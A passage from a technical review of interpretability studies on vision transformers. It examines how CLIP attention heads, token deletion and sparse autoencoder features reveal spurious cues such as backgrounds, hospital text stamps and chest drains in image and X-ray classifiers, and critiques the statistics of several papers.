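An earlier approach removes parts of the computation and leaves the image alone. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the residual connection, which makes the final class token a sum of everything the layers added to it. Each attention step is itself a sum over heads and tokens. The direct contribution of token *i* through head *h* of layer *l* is

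*c* = *a* *P* *W* *z*,

where *z* is the token before the layer, *a* the class token's attention to it, *W* the head's matrix for producing its output, and *P* the final projection into CLIP's shared space for images and text. Adding up the contributions at one position gives a map of the image, and adding up those of one head shows what that head supplies.

Nearly all the direct effect on the output came from the last four attention layers. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over many images, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one to three points. They then labelled the attention heads using a pool of 3,498 short text descriptions. Their method picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in a head's output between images, removes that direction from the output and repeats. Some heads had a clear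 theme, such as shapes, colours, counting or places.

They used these labels to correct a known shortcut. Waterbirds is a collection of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to mistake a landbird on water for a waterbird, or the reverse. The usual score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as concerned with location by their averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts (worst-group accuracy in %):

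| OpenCLIP model | Original | Location heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

In the Large model, the edit added 25.2 points, but the same edit on random heads added 10, so about 15 points of the gain came from the choice of heads. The Huge model gained much less, and its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. This drop shows that the background is sometimes a helpful cue, so removing it can lower accuracy.

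The edit removed heads rather than image positions, which matters when interpreting maps. Suppose the token for a patch of water contributes 2 units of "water" through a location head, and the bird's token contributes 1 unit through the same head because attention has copied background information into it. Removing the water token's contribution leaves 1 unit, while removing the head eliminates all 3. A head can therefore be a better target than a position when the cue has spread across the image. However, the decomposition covers only direct effects, so the edit would not remove a background cue that changes the inputs to other heads.

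*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) continues in this direction by looking for bias in individual attention heads, and it treats both gender and background as misleading attributes. Sparse autoencoders allow finer edits than editing whole heads, because one head can carry several kinds of information.

### Boxes, context and redundant cues

A bounding box only roughly marks the relevant evidence. If a photographer's name runs across the horse, token removal may find it, but both indices count it as part of the horse. Legitimate evidence can also lie outside the box. A person would also use the rest of the keyboard to recognise a space bar, and a puck the size of one patch may be impossible to identify without the ice and the players. An investigator has to test the model on images where the context changes, such as a puck on a table, to decide whether that context is a shortcut.

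Removing one token at a time also misses cues that can replace each other. If an image has two identical watermarks and either is enough for the model, both get an influence of zero. An effect can also be counted twice. When a watermark spans two patches and is readable only as a whole, deleting either patch removes the entire effect, so both patches get full credit for it in the map.

Kang and colleagues relate their measure to the Shapley value, which averages a token's effect over groups of other tokens of every size. Single-token removal covers only the case where all the other tokens are present, which has a weight of 1/196 in the average. Testing every pair would reveal two interchangeable watermarks, but an image has 19,110 pairs. It is more practical to delete connected regions or small groups of suspicious tokens.

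The evidence on storage in background tokens suggests another possible side effect of deletion, which Kang and colleagues did not test. Covering a patch of sky leaves its token available for storage, while deleting the token removes both the pixels and the storage place. If the sky token would have held information about a stamp in the corner, deleting it might lower the model's confidence even though the sky pixels were irrelevant, and the influence map would then highlight the sky. The effect could also be negligible, because the model may store the information in another plain patch's token instead.

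Kang and colleagues saw no outlier tokens in their three models, so this problem probably affects their results less than it would affect results from DINOv2-g. An investigator could check for it by replacing the suspicious patch with a similar piece of sky from the same photograph. If confidence falls when the token is deleted but not when its pixels are replaced, the model depends more on having a token at that position than on those particular pixels.

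## Chest X-rays: attention heads that look at text in the corner

Hospitals stamp text and side markers near the edges of chest X-rays, usually away from the lungs, so it is fairly easy to tell a stamp from a sign of disease. Earlier studies showed that convolutional networks use cues from the hospital.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from both systems together, but 0.805 and 0.733 when they tested each system separately. Sorting the images by hospital system alone gave 0.861, so much of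 the network's success probably came from telling the systems apart.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, took pairs of X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the letters marking left or right from one image to the other. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

### One head out of 144

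Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the part of a vision transformer that attends to such text. They measured the class token's attention in all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary photographs. On an X-ray with "D CLINO" written in the top-left corner, head 10 of layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch. No other head put more than 12.4% on one patch, and an equal split would give each patch 0.5%.

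They then ran the model on 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. For each image, they divided the head's mean attention to the top-left 3 by 3 patches by its mean attention to the central 6 by 6, which they treat as the lungs. The ratio was above 2 in 123 images (62%), which they call "spurious".

The 34.6% comes from one image. Across the 123 affected images, the nine corner patches each received 1.64% of the attention on average, or about 15% together. The corner-to-lung ratio averaged 57.5 in these images and 0.77 in the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report that this difference is highly significant, but they divided the images by that same ratio, so the test was bound to find a difference. Moving the threshold anywhere between 2 and 10 hardly changed the groups, which is more informative and suggests that the head behaves in two distinct ways.

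The images were not labeled for whether they have text in the corner. The affected corners had more local contrast than the others but not significantly more edges, although text normally adds both.

They repeated the search in two other models and tested the original head on a second dataset:

| Model | X-rays | Head | Affected images (%) | Mean ratio, affected | Mean ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
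| ViT-B/16 | COVID-19 collection | Layer 8, head 10 | 62 | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH ChestX-ray14 | Layer 8, head 10 | 79 | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-B | COVID-19 collection | Layer 9, head 2 | 88 | 11.8 | 1.11 |
| ViT-L/16 | COVID-19 collection | Layer 8, head 8 | 80 | 16.2 | 0.53 |

The pattern is therefore not limited to one model or dataset. But the study does not report how often randomly chosen heads pass the same threshold, so it is unclear how unusual these heads are in favouring the corner.

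### Covering the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi first tested whether the text attracts the head's attention by replacing the top-left 56 by 56 pixels with flat grey. Attention to the lungs rose 7.8-fold, and attention to the corner rose too. They attribute the rise in the corner to the contrast between the grey square and its surroundings. But the nine corner patches cover only 48 by 48 pixels at the model's input size, so all nine were uniformly grey. The head can therefore attend strongly to a corner that contains no text.

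They then used inpainting, which fills the area with texture that continues the surrounding image. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the affected images and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others.

The inpainting result rules out the possibility that the head attends to the top-left corner regardless of what is there. It does not show that the head responds to text, because inpainting also removes any other contrast, border or bright spot in the area.

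Part of the difference between the groups also arises because attention weights add up to one. In the affected images, the corner had about 15% of the attention. If all of it spread proportionally over the other patches, each would gain about 17%. In the remaining images, the corner had only 2.5%, so the other patches would gain less than 3%. The measured increase of 52% is larger than the expected 17%, but a fair comparison would also inpaint corners that attract the head without containing text.

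### What fine-tuning changed

Muhumuza and Kalenzi also trained the model further on 200 X-rays. When they updated only the last two layers, 122 of the 123 affected images remained affected. This doesn't test whether training preserves the behaviour, because layer 8 comes before the updated layers and its attention could not have changed.

Updating all 12 layers is a better test. After 15 passes through the data, 121 of the 123 images remained affected, and the overall rate rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, a net increase of two images. The mean ratio over all images fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut because the text helps to predict the diagnosis. But the lower ratio is evidence against this, and a head with no effect on the diagnosis would also be under little pressure to change.

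### Removing the heads

If a diagnosis depends on text the head attends to, removing the head should change predictions more often in the affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested this on two X-ray classifiers that others had fine-tuned. In the first, they removed two more heads from layers 7 and 9.

| Classifier | Heads removed | Predictions changed, affected images (%) | Predictions changed, others (%) | p |
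|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest diagnoses | 1 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.340 |
| Five chest diagnoses | 3 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.435 |

The p-values provide no evidence that removing the heads affects the two groups differently. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the model has a shortcut spread over many heads, so the others compensate when these are removed. They conclude that testing a model's outputs cannot reveal such a shortcut.

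The simpler interpretation is that the diagnoses do not depend on these heads. The researchers found the main head in a model trained on photographs, and that training would not have taught it to link hospital text with disease. Attention to the text shows only that the head reads from that position. Setting heads to zero also tends to exaggerate their importance, as the register experiments showed, so finding no specific effect is stronger evidence against such dependence than it would be with a less disruptive edit.

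Removing three heads provides only weak evidence of redundancy. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two additional heads because their attention was concentrated on few patches, and do not report corner-to-lung ratios for them. They interpret the main head's long attention distance (6.18) as a sign that it attends far from the centre. By the same reasoning, the other two, with distances of 2.00 and 2.28, attend near the centre and are poor candidates for reading text in the corner.

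A small effect is still possible. Removing the main head changed only ten predictions in the first classifier, six of them in affected images. With samples this small, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 6 percentage points in either direction.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured how inpainting the text changes attention, but not how it changes the classifiers' diagnoses. If removing the text changed the diagnoses but removing the heads did not, other parts of the model would have to be using the text. If neither changed the diagnoses, there would be no evidence of a shortcut in these images. Moving stamps between patients with different diagnoses, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, would be a stronger test.

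### Could the corner patch be an artifact token?

Artifact tokens attract attention and often lie near the edge of an image. If the corner patch had become one, the head could attend to it regardless of the text. Attention rose after grey masking, which fits this explanation because the masked patches closely resembled their neighbours.

Other evidence makes an artifact less likely. Affected corners had more local contrast, while artifacts tend to form in plain patches. Only one head concentrated so strongly on the corner, whereas an artifact would probably draw attention from several heads. Kang and colleagues also saw no outlier tokens in their label-supervised ViT-B/16. The inpainting test cannot settle the question, because changing the pixels could also change where an artifact forms.

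Muhumuza and Kalenzi report no token norms, so the first step would be to compare the corner token's norm with the others as they enter layer 8. If the corner token has an unusually large norm, Jiang and colleagues' edit could move the large activations to a test-time register. The result would indicate an artifact if the attention moved with them, or a response to the corner's content if it stayed there.

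Measuring the length of the corner token's value vector would help explain the null result. If the length is close to zero, making the token a null sink, the head could place a third of its attention there and still contribute almost nothing to the diagnosis.

An investigator could also paste the text elsewhere in the image, as with a watermark, then repeat the test with a meaningless mark of equal contrast to see whether the head responds specifically to text.

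### Chest drains as a known shortcut

The strongest recent evidence of a shortcut comes from an experiment that built one into the training data. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. They chose 1,152 training X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. They then trained a linear classifier on the average of the output tokens from RAD-DINO, a vision transformer trained on radiology images.

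They tested it on all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. Accuracy on the worst combination was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

To find the cue without drain labels, Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output tokens and kept the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, scored how likely each feature was to be a misleading cue. The high-scoring features included drains, electrode leads, text on the image and the image border. The researchers then trained new classifiers with a penalty for relying on directions derived from these features. Several of these classifiers matched or exceeded the worst-group accuracy of balanced training.

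Unlike the attention-head study, this experiment connects the features to the diagnosis, but only for the selected features as a group. It does not show how much the text alone contributed.

### Lesions, background and registers

In other medical images, the patch most similar to the class token often lies away from the disease. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, measured how often it fell inside the box around a lesion (in %):

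| Images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 7.1 | 69.0 |
| Skin lesions | 39.3 | 95.4 |
| Chest X-rays with pneumothorax | 4.0 | 41.0 |

Bai and colleagues interpret this as reliance on background shortcuts. But in the pneumothorax images, ranking patches by their similarity to the class token gave an AUC of only 0.29 for locating lesions. A score that far below 0.5 means lesion patches tend to be less similar to the class token than other patches are. Reversing the ranking would give 0.71, slightly better than the 0.70 of their best model, which also learned to outline lesions. The map may therefore be inverted rather than uninformative.

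They also gave the breast ultrasound model images with only the lesion or only the background. They used a silhouette score to measure how well the class tokens separated the three diagnoses. This score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.751 for complete images, 0.631 for background alone and 0.250 for lesions alone. The background contains information about the diagnosis, but some of that information could come from the gap where the lesion was. One of the three diagnoses is "normal", so a gap would suggest that the image belongs to one of the other two.

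Adding registers does not necessarily make high-norm patch tokens fall on the relevant tissue. For retinal scans, *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* reports the correlation between high token norms and the presence of retinal layers. It was −0.13 for DINOv2-S and −0.19 for a version with registers, so high norms tended slightly to fall outside the retinal layers in both. In one dataset, a single token from a low-information patch predicted the diagnosis with 84% accuracy without registers and 87% with them. The token may hold a copy of information about the disease, or a cue such as the type of scanner.

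A patch token can also contain a mark that is missing from the image-level vector. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, added tiny marks and blurred spots to X-rays and ran them through five vision transformers. Probes on the class token detected the changes with an AUC of 0.500 to 0.524, close to chance. Probes on the tokens at the altered location reached almost 1.0, although choosing those tokens required knowing the location in advance.

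Deleting tokens tests which ones a prediction depends on. In *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025) did this with images of colon polyps. They repeatedly deleted the token whose loss lowered the model's confidence most, until the prediction changed to "no polyp". Most of the examples they show highlight the polyp, but some influential tokens have no medical relevance, especially in MAE and a model trained from scratch. They do not count how often this happens. Applying the same procedure to the X-ray classifiers would show whether the corner patches are among the first tokens deleted.
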